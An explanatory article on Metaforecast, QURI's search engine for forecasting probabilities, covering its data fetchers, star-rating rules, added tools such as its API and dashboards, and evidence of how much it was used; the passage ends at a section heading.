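# Metaforecast, QURI's forecast search engine, and the lessons of maintaining it

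## What Metaforecast was and the problem it addressed

Metaforecast was a free website for looking up the probabilities of future events. A visitor typed a word such as "China" or "semiconductors" into a search box, and the site returned a list of questions from many forecasting sites, each with its current probability and a link to the original. Metaforecast had no forecasters of its own. QURI, the nonprofit behind it, described it on the site's About page as "a search engine for probabilities" and also suggested searching for "North Korea" and "X-risk" (existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival).

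A forecasting "question" must concern an outcome that somebody can check later, usually by a deadline. In *Metaforecast update* (2021), Nuño Sempere, who built the site, gave the example of whether more than 2.5 million people would pass through US airport security on any single day before the end of that year. In mid-August, traders on Polymarket, an online market for such bets, put the chance at 45%.

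Sempere worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small team where he was the full-time researcher for a few years. Ozzie Gooen had founded QURI in 2019 because, as he later wrote in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), he was excited about projects "at the intersection of epistemics and software", epistemics being the study of how people form and test their beliefs. Sempere also knew the forecasting sites from competing on them. Sempere (2021) reported in *Forecasting Newsletter* that he had come fifth of 646 in the first season of CSET Foretell, a forecasting site run by a think tank on security and technology, and that his team of three had finished far ahead of the other teams.

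### Where the probabilities came from

The numbers on a Metaforecast results page looked alike but arose in quite different ways.

Users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open don't stake money. They enter their own probability for a question and can change it later. The site combines the entries into a single crowd figure and scores the users once the outcome is known. People take part for points and standing, and sometimes for prizes. One Metaculus question, open from 2016 until 1 January 2020, asked about a major pandemic of natural origin before 2026. The crowd had given it 36%, according to *2020: Forecasting in Review*, Sempere's survey of that year. A single site can combine forecasts in more than one way. A reader of *Introducing Metaforecast*, the launch announcement, pointed out on the discussion forum LessWrong that Metaculus displayed an unweighted community figure while a question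 was open to new forecasts, and after it closed, a second figure that gave more weight to users with good records.

PredictIt, Polymarket and Smarkets are real-money markets, where prices serve as probabilities. For example, a contract might sell for 63 cents and pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event has a 75% chance expects to gain 12 cents by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% sells. The price they settle on, in cents, can be read as a percentage chance. Smarkets is a betting exchange, where customers bet against one another, but the logic is the same.

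A market price only approximates a probability, and the approximation gets worse near 0% and 100%. At the start of February 2021, when Joe Biden was already in office, a Polymarket contract that would pay out if Donald Trump was not president on 31 March still cost 97 to 98 cents after fees. Hardly anyone can have thought that Trump had a 2% chance, but a buyer would earn only two or three cents on the dollar and had to move money onto the site and leave it there until the end of March. QURI warned on Metaforecast's About page that prediction markets rarely go above 95% or below 5%.

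Manifold, which Metaforecast added after launch, runs the same kind of trading with play money. The price still moves as people buy and sell, but a wrong bet only lowers their score on the site.

Good Judgment, which also runs Good Judgment Open, sells forecasts from a panel of people it calls superforecasters, chosen for their record. Its name goes back to a forecasting programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. A leading user of Good Judgment Open had just joined the panel when Sempere wrote his March 2021 newsletter. Good Judgment publishes the panel's combined estimates on a web page, but an outsider can't easily tell how many people contributed to each one.

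### The argument for a single index

Sempere had put a first version online by the start of February 2021. It covered nine sources, and he said he would update it daily for the next month. The proper launch followed on 7 March, when Sempere and Gooen (2021) explained in *Introducing Metaforecast* what they thought the site was for.

Sempere and Gooen wrote that forecasting is a public good because it provides information to the public. Economists use the term for things that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, and a published probability fits that well enough. Many new platforms with different rules and rewards had appeared in the previous few years. Sempere and Gooen thought this variety had been great for experimentation, but it had also scattered the forecasts, which in their view made them far less useful to potential readers.

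Without an index, a reader had to know which sites might cover her topic and search each one. She then had to check whether the questions she found were really the same. One site might have a question on whether a prime minister will leave office before July, and another on whether he will still be in office at the end of December. Both probabilities can be right even if they seem to conflict. Finally, she had to convert the forecasts to a common format. A bookmaker's odds of 3 to 1 against mean a 25% chance. A question about a date may have a curve that spreads the chances over many possible dates instead of a single probability, so a reader who wants the chance of the event before 2030 has to add up the part of the curve before 2030.

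Some people compared forecasts across platforms by hand. In March 2021, a Metaculus user listed the differing odds that several platforms gave on the Olympics, and the comment was among the site's most popular that month, according to a list Sempere shared. This is weak evidence of demand, and it comes from forecasters rather than the wider public the argument was about, but it does show that the comparison took effort and that others appreciated it.

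A site called PredictWise was already devoted to collecting odds in one place. A reader of the launch announcement said they had not checked what alternatives existed, and the closest anyone suggested was The Odds API, a service that gathers data from betting houses and focuses on sport. There seems to have been no broad, free index that ordinary people could search and that showed volunteer forecasts alongside market prices.

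### What the launch version contained

At launch Metaforecast covered about 2,100 active questions from more than ten platforms. About 1,200 of them were on Metaculus, so by that count the questions were less scattered than the argument for the site suggests. Someone who searched only Metaculus could already find more than half of them. For a regular Metaculus user, Metaforecast added the roughly 900 questions from the other platforms and, most importantly, made it possible to see prices from real-money prediction markets beside the crowd's estimates on the same subject.

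The index also included 17,000 public models from Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool maintained by QURI in which a cell can hold a range of values instead of a single number. Sempere and Gooen acknowledged that these "aren't exactly forecasts", though some were and many could help a forecaster. The models outnumbered the real forecasting questions eight to one and could easily have crowded them out of search results. Every Guesstimate model had one star on the site's five-star reliability scale, so the announcement's sample searches for "Biden" and "Germany" excluded them by filtering out anything below two stars. The index also had forecasts published by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, each from its own work.

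The site showed the latest probability and a short summary, but not how the probability had changed over time. The launch version handled the easier of the mismatched formats that its makers complained about, converting odds and prices into percentages. It could not show distributions, so when a Metaculus question asked for a number or a date, Metaforecast listed the question without the crowd's answer.

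All this had taken a few weeks. *Introducing Metaforecast* credits Sempere with leading the work and Gooen with supporting it and writing much of the announcement, and attributes the speed to skills and technology they had already developed. They called the site an experimental QURI project. They expected to support it with minor updates for at least a year and gauge interest before deciding whether to do more. This was much longer than the month Sempere had offered in February, but it was still a short-term expectation. They also invited others to contribute code or use the idea to build their own sites.

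Although Metaforecast was an experiment, they listed many things they might add, including user accounts, scores for how important a question was, formal categories, and an API through which other programs could request the data. They also mentioned, as an unlikely addition, a browser extension that would guess which forecasts were relevant to a news article and show them to the reader. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the announcement also appeared, someone suggested that a passable extension with a hundred users might not be too hard to make. A person who had written extensions before was doubtful, because each browser needs its own version, browser makers keep changing their standards, and it is tricky to identify the text that matters on a page well enough to make the extension worth having. Metaforecast had a similar weakness because it relied on more than ten other organisations'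 websites staying roughly the same.

### Difficulties the makers already saw

The work had shown Sempere and Gooen that there were many questions with little organization among them. They wrote that almost all the titles were "rather ad-hoc". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the problem was that two sites might word the same topic so differently that a search would miss one of them, or that it was hard to tell from a title what a question was about.

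The project replied that terminology was a lesser worry, since most questions used fairly basic terms. The bigger problem was that the questions had no order, so readers had "very little clue what kinds of things are forecasted". In Wikidata, a free database that stores facts in structured entries, anyone who wants a fact about Barack Obama can go to his entry and knows roughly where to look. Forecasting questions were more like one long list of facts in nearly random order, some about Obama and some about Obama and one or two other people. The project predicted that questions would eventually take on a structure like Wikidata's, and that there would then be far more of them.

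This is a more serious problem than untidy titles because even a good search engine cannot fix it. Search helps people who already know what to look for, and someone who doesn't know that a fantasy league forecasts US Supreme Court decisions won't search for its numbers.

It is less clear whether Wikidata was a realistic model. Its editors all work on one database, whereas forecasting platforms each write their own questions for their own users, and an aggregator can only categorize them afterwards. Medicine has the kind of agreed classification that makes questions easy to file, but it took decades of research to develop. Wikidata is also somewhat less orderly than the comparison implies. In another LessWrong discussion about forecasting, a Wikidata administrator noted that the database can report values from several sources, and thought the CIA's World Factbook was a steadier basis for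 questions about population or GDP.

The other difficulty Sempere and Gooen named was that most public platforms, in their view, had question lists and interfaces that suited forecasters and narrow interest groups but did little for onlookers. Sempere had run into this a few weeks earlier with Hypermind, a forecasting site with prize contests, where he warned that people might not find a new contest unless they first created an account and looked around. Platforms have little incentive to serve onlookers, because they depend on people who make forecasts and gain little from people who only read them.

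Sempere and Gooen found only a few public dashboards, which are pages designed to show readers one set of questions with up-to-date figures, and these were often not well made. The dashboards had curated lists and a record of past values, both of which Metaforecast lacked at launch, but Metaforecast covered a wider range of questions. Its makers suspected that experienced users would want power and detail, while most people would do better with something curated and simple. Metaforecast's search box, with advanced options over thousands of unsorted questions, was closer to what the experienced users wanted.

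### Timeline

- 7 March 2021: Sempere and Gooen launch Metaforecast with about 2,100 active questions.
- 16 August 2021: Sempere publishes the first update. The site now has a bit over 3,500 questions, better search and four new platforms, among them Kalshi and Betfair.
- November 2022: a second update announces an API, charts of how a probability has changed, and dashboards that users can put together themselves.
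- June 2026: Gooen announces that QURI will wind Metaforecast down, adding that it has not worked for some time.

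## How it collected questions and rated their reliability

In the August 2021 update, Sempere printed the whole database record for Polymarket's question about US airport security, which makes that question easy to follow through the system. A fetcher downloaded the question on the evening of 13 August.

### From platform to record

Every platform needed its own fetcher. Some platforms offer an API, but for others the fetcher had to extract the figures from web pages. CSET Foretell, Good Judgment Open and Hypermind required a login. In the notes released with the first version of the code, QURI (2021) told users to open an account on each of these sites, make a prediction or browse some questions, and copy the session cookie (the token that identifies a logged-in user) into a settings file. Another fetcher, which QURI listed as requiring a Google access key, collected the predictions of a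 single forecaster, Peter Wildeford.

The fetchers ran once a day. According to Metaforecast's later notes for developers, the database update started at 3:00 UTC and the front page update at 6:00, and either could briefly take the site down. In one version of the code, which Sempere keeps on his own server, the Metaculus fetcher paused for a second before requesting each question's full description. At that rate, the 1,200 Metaculus questions at launch would have taken at least 20 minutes. Daily updates are enough for a question about 2030, but a market price can move a long way in an hour, and Metaforecast showed the old price until the next update.

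Each fetcher converted its downloads into records with the same basic layout. The airport record starts with the question's title, its web address, the name of the platform and a description from Polymarket. It then lists the options, "Yes" with a probability of 0.4516 and "No" with 0.5483. A question about an election could have an option for each candidate. The next fields give the time of the download and the quality indicators: 12 forecasts, liquidity of 5,807.70, a trading volume of 540.73, and 4 stars. The last field repeats the names of the options as plain text for the search engine, so that someone who types in a candidate's name can find a question that mentions her only in the options.

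Traders don't enter forecasts, so the 12 forecasts are presumably trades, and if so they averaged about $45 each. Liquidity is the dollar amount available to trade against, and volume is the dollar amount that has changed hands. Liquidity here was more than ten times volume. Pushing the price far from 45% would have cost a fair amount, but hardly anyone had tried.

Platforms supplied different indicators. A Metaculus record had only the number of forecasts, while a record from Kalshi, a US prediction market, also had the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. Sempere warned users that the data's layout varied by platform and might change.

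Metaforecast even calculated probabilities differently for different platforms. For Kalshi, the fetcher divided the price of the last trade by 100. For Insight Prediction, a market that Metaforecast added later, Sempere's code took the geometric mean of the best buying and selling prices (the square root of their product), and then the geometric mean of that figure and the last price. If buyers offer 40 cents, sellers ask 50 and the last trade was at 48, the Kalshi method gives 48% and the Insight method gives about 46%. The difference is small, but a reader comparing two markets on the site could not have known that part of the difference in probability came from the calculation.

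Metaforecast listed each platform's forecast separately and did not combine them. If three platforms had a question on the same election, a search returned three probabilities, and the reader had to decide how to interpret them. Combining them would have required someone to match up the questions and decide how much weight to give each platform. The stars gave readers some help with the weighting, but the site never used them as weights.

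### What the fetchers left out

Later versions of Metaforecast still lacked the crowd's answers to Metaculus questions about numbers and dates, because the code filled in probabilities only for yes-or-no questions. Metaculus lets its staff and users group related questions under one heading. The fetcher split each group into separate records and put each question's name in brackets after the shared title.

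From the start, the code dropped Metaculus questions with fewer than 10 predictions, and did the same for Elicit, a research tool from the organisation Ought where people could also record forecasts. *Introducing Metaforecast* asks how a Metaculus question with three predictions compares with one from Good Judgment's superforecasters. The filter somewhat weakens this example, because it would have kept such a question out of the index.

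The site took only political markets from Smarkets, leaving out its sports betting. For Insight Prediction, Sempere filtered out sport by category, with a list that included golf, baseball and the World Cup, and also by title. The code rejected any title containing "NFL", "Premier League" or the word "vs", a crude test that would also have rejected a market called "Trump vs Biden". The site also took questions only from selected communities on Foretold, a smaller forecasting site, and from certain Hypermind and Good Judgment dashboards.

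This filtering is reasonable in an index of public affairs, but a visitor whose search found nothing could not tell whether nobody had forecast the topic or a filter had removed the question.

### Search and storage

The first search engine ran in the visitor's browser, which downloaded the entire database with the page. A script searched it using Fuse.js, an open-source library for approximate matching. This was simple to write and didn't need an always-on server, but the page loaded slowly, and Sempere found the search itself slow and not very good.

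By August 2021 Sempere had switched to Algolia, a commercial search service. Algolia handles synonyms and plurals, ignores words like "the", and prepares its index in advance, so complicated searches take no noticeable extra time. He was sorry to give up an open-source tool, but thought Algolia "very noticeably better". It was also free for up to 10,000 records, and Metaforecast had about 3,500 questions. He had considered Elasticsearch, which he described as an open-source alternative, but avoided it because of its reputation for being more complex.

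Metaforecast eventually switched its search from Algolia to Elasticsearch. QURI (2022) still listed Algolia in the March 2022 version of the code, and the later notes list Elasticsearch instead. QURI does not seem to have published a reason. *Metaforecast late 2022 update* (2022) does not mention the change, though it has a section on infrastructure. The index may have been outgrowing Algolia's free limit. While the site was still on Algolia, Sempere rewrote the Manifold fetcher to download every page of markets instead of only the first, and Manifold has a great many markets because its users create them. But this is a guess, and cost or a wish to return to open source would explain the switch equally well.

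Metaforecast's storage also changed more than once. In February 2021 the data was in Airtable, an online spreadsheet service. It then moved to MongoDB, a database that stores each record as a document and doesn't require all documents to have the same fields, which suited records whose quality indicators differed from platform to platform. Later it moved to Postgres, which keeps data in tables with defined columns. For a while the code worked with both databases, and QURI marked the MongoDB address as "no longer really needed" in the setup instructions. The developers removed support for MongoDB on 28 March 2022.

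*Metaforecast late 2022 update* describes greater stability as the aim of all the infrastructure work, which also included simplifying the backend and moving from JavaScript to TypeScript, a version of the language that catches many errors before a program runs. It does not explain why Postgres in particular would be more stable. Defined columns do make it harder for a faulty fetcher to save a malformed record unnoticed, which matters on a site with so many fetchers.

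### The star rules

Makers of an index like this have to say something about quality, because a list that treats a forecast by three people like one by three thousand will mislead its readers. Metaforecast's answer was the star rating. A rule for each platform looked at one or two quality indicators and returned a whole number of stars. The launch announcement printed Sempere's own version of the rules:

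| Platform | Stars |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment (superforecasters) | 4 |
| Metaculus | 2 below 100 forecasts, 3 from 101 to 300, 4 above 300 |
| Hypermind | 3 |
| Good Judgment Open | 2 below 100 forecasts, otherwise 3 |
| Polymarket | 3 if liquidity is above $1,000, otherwise 2 |
| PredictIt, Smarkets, Foretold, GiveWell, Open Philanthropy | 2 |
| CSET Foretell | 1 below 100 forecasts, otherwise 2 |
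| Elicit, Omen, Guesstimate | 1 |

(Omen was a small cryptocurrency market with very few active questions.)

A question with 250 forecasts earned 3 stars on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, but 2 on CSET Foretell. Another hundred forecasts would have raised it to 4 stars on Metaculus without changing its rating on the other two. A Foretell question could never get more stars than a Metaculus question with 101 forecasts, however many people took part. No rating in the table reached 5 stars.

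Visitors could filter results by a minimum number of stars. Based on the ratings in Sempere's table, a minimum of three hid everything from PredictIt, Smarkets and CSET Foretell. A later version of the site suggested lowering the minimum when a search returned no results.

The airport question had more than $5,800 in liquidity, which should have earned it 3 stars under the table, but it was recorded with 4. The table contained only Sempere's opinions, whereas the site by then averaged several people's judgments, and *Introducing Metaforecast* notes that this "mostly just increased Polymarket's rating". In the first version, a month before launch, every Polymarket question had 2 stars, and QURI tentatively ranked the platform slightly below PredictIt. Within about six months, the rating for a question like this one had risen from 2 stars to 4. The explanation given was that other people thought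 more highly of Polymarket, and it included no accuracy figures.

In the source code, each platform's rule could contain up to three small functions, named "nuno", "eli" and "misha" after the raters, and the program averaged their results and rounded to a whole number. Two disabled lines in the rule for Kalshi hint at how the other two raters viewed real-money markets. Eli's line would have given 4 stars, or 5 to a market with a lot of interest, and Misha's would always have given 4. Kalshi was very new when Metaforecast added it, so Sempere may have copied these lines from the rule for an older market. If Eli and Misha both gave the airport question 4 stars and Sempere gave it 3, the average was 3.67, which rounds to the 4 in the record.

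Averaging gave every Metaculus question in the index 3 stars. In Sempere's code, his own function still gave 2, 3 or 4 stars depending on the number of forecasts, but Eli's and Misha's always gave 3. A question with 50 forecasts therefore averaged 2.67 and one with 2,000 averaged 3.33, and both round to 3. The launch announcement had called it obvious that a Metaculus question with 2,000 predictions was more robust than one with 3, but the ratings no longer reflected that difference. Showing the decimals would have fixed this.

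Ratings for platforms that joined later often weren't averages. Those for Kalshi, Manifold and Insight Prediction used Sempere's function alone. He gave an Insight market 4 stars for a trading volume above $10,000, 3 above $1,000 and 2 otherwise, while a Manifold market could get 2 at most. Kalshi's rating depended on trading volume and the number of open contracts, and dropped by a star if the probability was above 90% or below 10%. This was sensible because market prices track very likely and very unlikely events poorly. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, an analysis of trading costs on Polymarket, last updated in October 2026, provides some newer support for the adjustment. It found much wider spreads on low-probability outcomes, and a wide spread leaves more room for the true chance to differ from the displayed price.

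### Could the ratings have measured accuracy?

The stars record what a few experienced forecasters thought of the platforms they used. QURI acknowledged on the site's About page that the ratings had "a strong subjective component". In the notes for developers, Sempere added that he was least sure about Smarkets, Hypermind and the bookmakers Ladbrokes and William Hill, because he had used them less. The stars shown to visitors did not indicate which ratings were less certain.

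A reader of the launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the ratings should ideally be based on each platform's record, meaning its calibration (whether things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and its resolution (how well it separates what will happen from what won't). The makers agreed, and also agreed that there was not enough data yet. They had asked the volunteers for a rule that turned the available indicators into stars, not for direct estimates of the platforms' accuracy. For example, a rule might give 3 stars, but only 2 when the probability was above 90% or below 10%.

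In their reply, the makers also raised a harder problem, which is that platforms ask different questions, and some questions are much easier to forecast than others. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A platform that asks only about events with a true chance of 95%, and always forecasts 95%, will average about 0.05. A platform that asks only about events with a true chance of 50%, and always forecasts 50%, will score 0.25, though neither platform could have done any better. Comparing them fairly requires an estimate of how hard each question was, and the makers knew of no accepted way to do this across different sets of questions. They expected historical data to help a great deal, but only together with extra assumptions.

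Their replies also contain two definitions of a star rating. The first is a score adjusted for difficulty, so if the same question appears on two platforms, the reader should trust the one with more stars. This definition gives the two imaginary platforms above the same rating, and it helps someone choosing between platforms. Under the second, a platform that mostly asked easy questions and nearly always got them right should have more stars, although its questions might appear lower in the search results for being trivial. This gives the imaginary platform with the easy questions the higher rating, and it helps someone who has found a single number judge how far off it may be. One row of stars cannot show both ratings, and the makers never settled on a definition.

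The reader then asked how the ratings would become less subjective as track records grew, as the announcement had predicted, if nobody had solved the problem of questions differing in difficulty. The most direct way around this is to compare platforms only on questions they share, and an index of many platforms is a good place to find them. Metaforecast saved a copy of its data every day, but it lacked the outcomes, because its fetchers were meant to collect open questions and dropped each one once it had closed or its answer was known. The Metaculus records had a field for the result, but it must rarely have been filled, since the code skipped questions past their resolution date.

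A to-do list in the code included "Add database of resolutions", meaning a record of how questions turned out. The item is unticked in Sempere's copy, and it was still on the list in QURI's *metaforecast* code repository when QURI archived that repository in March 2025 and moved the code elsewhere. The notes in that repository still describe the stars as a matter of judgment. The closest thing to a revision based on results was another item on the list, a plan to update Manifold's stars using a Manifold newsletter about the US midterm elections. An election would have been a good place to start, since many platforms forecast the same races.

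Research since then suggests that a rating for a whole platform, even an accurate one, would have hidden large differences in reliability between its markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, time to the deadline, subject, the combination of the two and trade size together explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration. Metaforecast's rules did not use subject or deadline, so a Kalshi market on inflation next week and one on an election next year had the same number of stars if their trading figures and probabilities were similar.

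Le did not compare platforms on matched questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 analyses from October 2024 to May 2026, describes how Metaculus has used matched questions in its own research. In four quarterly tournaments and a continuing leaderboard, AI forecasting bots and the site's best human forecasters answered the same questions, so neither side could benefit from easier ones. But those contests rank bots and people rather than platforms, so they can't be used to judge whether a Metaculus forecast deserves more stars than a Polymarket price.

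## The tools added after launch and how much they were used

At launch, people had to visit metaforecast.org to use the index. Most of the tools that Sempere and QURI added over the next 20 months put its forecasts in other places, such as blog posts, Twitter, chat servers and other people's programs.

The index also grew, to a bit over 3,500 questions by August 2021, about two-thirds more than in March. Its new sources included Rootclaim, which publishes probabilities for competing explanations of disputed events, and CoupCast, which estimates the risk of coups. QURI does not seem to have published a later total, but it was probably much higher, since Manifold alone had about 10,000 markets by November 2022, according to *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022), a round-up of projects funded through the blog Astral Codex Ten.

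### Images, charts and embedded questions

The first of these tools, added in August 2021, was for bloggers. When a visitor clicked "Capture" on a question, the site made an image of it, uploaded the image to the hosting service Imgur, and produced code for embedding it in a post with a link to the original question. Sempere admitted that this was no different from taking a screenshot, but he thought people might use it because it was a bit faster. Imgur allowed each user about 50 images an hour, which is plenty for a blog post.

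He tried it out by posting Metaforecast's COVID forecasts on LessWrong without commentary. He hoped readers would analyse them or, as he thought more likely, capture forecasts for their own posts. Nobody seems to have counted how many did either.

A captured image never changes. This suits a writer who wants to record what forecasters thought at the time of writing, but a reader who finds the post a year later sees an outdated forecast. Sempere said that a "true embed", which a server would redraw when the forecast changed, would take further work.

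QURI had done that work by November 2022. Each question now had its own page with a chart of its past probabilities, the full description and the quality indicators. People could embed the chart in other websites by pasting in a few lines of code. *Metaforecast late 2022 update* gives an example with a Betfair question. They needed the question's ID, which was in the page's web address or could be displayed through a setting in the advanced options. The charts were still fairly slow to load. They presumably used the database copies that Metaforecast saved each day, in which case they could not show changes within a day or anything from before the copies began.

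Sempere also wanted people to be able to embed questions and dashboards in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the site's likely users already read and wrote. He was trying to arrange this with the team at Manifold, who had already done it for their own markets. The feature was still marked "in progress" on the developers' to-do list when QURI archived the code repository in March 2025.

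### Data for other programs

From the start, programmers could get the data as a single file. In August 2021, Sempere opened the database to the public and published a short script that downloaded all of it. Downloading everything was wasteful for a program that needed only a few questions.

The GraphQL API, which was running by April 2022, fixed this. In GraphQL, the program making a request lists the fields it wants and receives only those. The sample query in the November update requests the first 1,000 questions, with each one's title, web address, description, options, probabilities, number of forecasts and stars. The reply also includes a marker for the last question in the batch, so the program can request the next batch from there. Vyacheslav Matyuhin, the developer responsible for the API, also made the website use it. This was good for outside users, because a fault in the API was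 likely to show up on the site, where QURI would notice it.

The best-known outside service to use the data was Ought's Elicit. Sempere built a search tool in Elicit that used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to match questions by meaning. Metaforecast's own search compared words, so a search for "invasion of Taiwan" could miss a question about Chinese troops landing on the island. Sempere thought the GPT-3 search was vastly better, though he published no comparison. Only people with access to Elicit's development tools could use it, and he stopped regularly updating the copy of the database it ran on. QURI later listed Elicit as a previous integration on Metaforecast's About page.

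Fletcher, a bot for the chat service Discord, searched Metaforecast's index when someone in a chat typed "!metaforecast" and a search term. QURI described Fletcher as popular, but a Discord bot can have dozens of commands, and there are no figures for how often people used this one.

At least one developer outside QURI, danwahl, built a tool that used Metaforecast. His *predictable-news-bot* posted daily Twitter updates about Metaforecast questions, by default only when a probability had changed by at least five percentage points. This is a good use of an index with thousands of questions, because readers don't need to know what to search for. The project was small, with eight recorded changes to its code.

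### Dashboards

By November 2022, visitors to Metaforecast could make their own dashboards by choosing a set of questions, then link to the page or embed it in another site. Dashboards got around the index's lack of order, one of its worst problems, because one person who knew a subject could pick out the relevant questions for everyone else.

Global Guessing, a site about geopolitical forecasting, embedded a dashboard on global markets and inflation and used others on its page of forecasts about Russia and Ukraine. Its co-founder Clay Graubard also made dashboards and gave QURI feedback, so he was closer to a collaborator than to an outside user.

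No other site seems to have followed. In June 2025, Sempere reported in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* that the dashboards "didn't take off". This is the clearest statement anyone has made about how much a Metaforecast tool was used, and Sempere had the most reason to want the tool to succeed. He gave no numbers or explanation. One possible reason is that few people are willing to work unpaid on making a dashboard and replacing its questions as they close.

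### The Twitter bot

The @metaforecast Twitter bot was already working in 2021, when Sempere applied for a grant to extend it. In *ACX application 2021 public* (2021), he proposed that it also record people's predictions and bets, resolve them once the outcome was known, and keep a tally for each person.

He had three uses in mind. Bets by experienced forecasters could go into Metaforecast, which already listed the predictions of a few individuals. Ordinary users could keep track of their own bets without a spreadsheet, and others might copy them. The most ambitious use was holding pundits to account. Pundits had not wanted to take part in an earlier proposal, the Alpha Pundits challenge, but a bot could record what they had already said in public.

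Sempere was 95% confident of producing a working bot, and gave a 50% chance that a small number of people would use it regularly. He gave a 10% chance that it would become as familiar as Thread Reader, a popular bot that turns a series of tweets into one page, and a less than 5% chance that it would meaningfully improve discussion on Twitter.

He was unusually frank for a grant application, both in giving these numbers and in explaining why he hesitated. The bot would be worth building only if many people used it, and he described his ability to make something go viral as "quite minimal". He thought the project made sense only with the backing of something like Astral Codex Ten, presumably because the blog had a large audience that already liked forecasting.

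It is unclear whether he ever finished the bot's new functions. The November 2022 update covers the API, charts and dashboards but not the bot, and "Allow users to record their own predictions" was still on Metaforecast's to-do list in 2025. QURI's list of integrations includes the bot but doesn't describe what it could do by then.

### What was planned and what was built

Metaforecast later gained several items from the launch announcement's list of future work, including an API and more platforms. It added Betfair, which Sempere and Gooen had named as a candidate, within months, and the bookmaker William Hill appears in later notes. Question history and dashboards filled two gaps they had pointed out in their own site.

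User accounts, importance scores, the browser extension and formal categories for organizing the questions do not appear in either of the site's two public updates, on its About page or in the developers' notes. QURI may have experimented with them privately, but there is no sign that visitors ever had them.

The Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the browser extension raised practical objections about different browsers and changing standards. One reader thought a passable version might not be too hard to make, with 30 to 300 users doing important work in mind rather than millions. The hardest step is guessing what a page is about, so the reader suggested using the tags or keywords that many websites attach to their pages, as academic papers do. The extension would show the highest-ranked forecasts for each tag. Someone reading about the history of Russia's nuclear arsenal would see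 forecasts about nuclear weapons in general, which might be good enough.

This would have avoided interpreting the text but required more from Metaforecast. To show the highest-ranked forecasts on nuclear weapons, the extension would have needed the categories to find the relevant questions and the importance scores to rank them, and Metaforecast never added either. Without them, the extension could only have run each keyword through the ordinary search, which might have returned the sort of results that the doubtful developer in the thread expected to be annoying most of the time.

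### Evidence of use

Neither QURI nor Sempere seems to have published figures for visitors, searches or API requests, though it was not unusual for similar projects to do so. Manifold had an average of 300 daily users, according to its entry in the 2022 round-up of funded projects. The summary for Metaforecast describes improvements to the software but doesn't include the number of users.

The same round-up reports that Sempere rated his progress 8 out of 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. The average project rated itself 6.5. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noted that people might be inflating their progress to look good. Even if the 8 is accurate, it reflects development rather than use, since the project's reported achievement was a better backend.

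Some people valued the site. One reader changed a weak upvote on the launch announcement to a strong one after using Metaforecast and finding it quite helpful. Alexander (2021), in *ACX Grants Results*, reported that people in forecasting had told him they really appreciated Sempere's work. This suggests that Metaforecast had a following among forecasters, the people most likely to know about it, but doesn't show how large that following was.

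The launch announcement reached at least 115 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, while the November 2022 update got 39 points and no comments. Forum scores don't measure usage, so this drop doesn't show that interest in Metaforecast had collapsed.

In a post from November 2020, now part of *NunoSempere's Quick takes* (2020), Sempere had already listed reasons why upvotes track impact poorly. Introductory material, well-known authors and posts that happen to appear at a good time get more upvotes, and some valuable projects don't suit a post at all. Another user replied that accessible writing also does more good because more people read it, and thought the correlation was somewhere between weak and strong. But Sempere's point applies well to these two posts, because one introduced a new website that anyone could try and the other was largely about an API and a change of database. The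 second would probably have scored lower even if the site's traffic had doubled.

Research papers usually name the data they use, and none seem to have used Metaforecast's. *Iqisa*, a software library for working with forecasting datasets, lists the Metaforecast API only as a possible future source.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, needed questions from several platforms. Metaforecast already collected such questions, but *ForecastBench* compiled its own directly from the platforms, favouring markets with high liquidity. It also stored each question's outcome, which it needed to score the forecasts. Metaforecast could have supplied the questions and the liquidity figures but not the outcomes, so for this kind of research the missing outcomes were a greater obstacle than any lack of publicity. A plan to release the saved daily copies of Metaforecast's database,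 which would have helped researchers study how forecasts changed, was also still on the to-do list in 2025.

### Whether distribution was the problem

In October 2025, Sempere offered a general explanation for why tools like these fail. He wrote that people in and around effective altruism who built tools for forecasting and epistemics often neglected distribution, the work of getting a product to its users. He cited a saying among startup founders that first-time founders are obsessed with product and second-time founders with distribution. He expected that the people who neglected it would probably fail, because their tools would have too few users to justify the effort of making them.

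The discussion below his post included view counts for an interview about drones and AI in warfare: 169 on the Effective Altruism Forum, 3,000 on the newsletter service Substack, 17,000 on Reddit and 31,000 on Twitter. A view on Twitter may be only a glance, but someone who published only on the forum would still have missed nearly all of the possible readers.

When a reader asked which tools he meant, Sempere named two QURI projects: RoastMyPost, which reviews draft posts, and Squiggle, a programming language for estimates. He did not name Metaforecast, so applying the argument to it is an inference, and it fits only partly. QURI announced the site's updates mainly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers were already unusually interested in forecasting. But image capture, the embeds, the Discord command and the Twitter bot were all attempts at distribution, since they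 put forecasts where people already spent their time. They all depended on other people, such as bloggers, website owners or Discord users, choosing to use them, and there is little sign that QURI had anyone whose job was to persuade those people.

It is also possible that few people wanted the product. Many news readers may be content with a journalist's "likely" and not want to look up a percentage. If so, better publicity would have brought visitors who came once and did not return. Figures for returning visitors could distinguish between the two explanations, but QURI has not published any.

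Gooen replied to Sempere on 1 November that the post felt "highly targeted". He accepted the criticism and said he would like to improve. But he found it hard to make good technical progress, run the basics of a nonprofit and do outreach all at once with a tiny team, which by then was mostly himself. Sempere answered that he liked the work and wished more people knew about it, because that would bring QURI more resources to continue. Gooen, however, had nobody to do the outreach needed to get those resources.

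## Who kept it running, what that cost, and how it ended

QURI was short of people for both upkeep and outreach. For most of Metaforecast's life, Sempere and others at QURI maintained the site in whatever time they could spare from other work. The main exception was a few months in 2022.

### The grant and the rebuild

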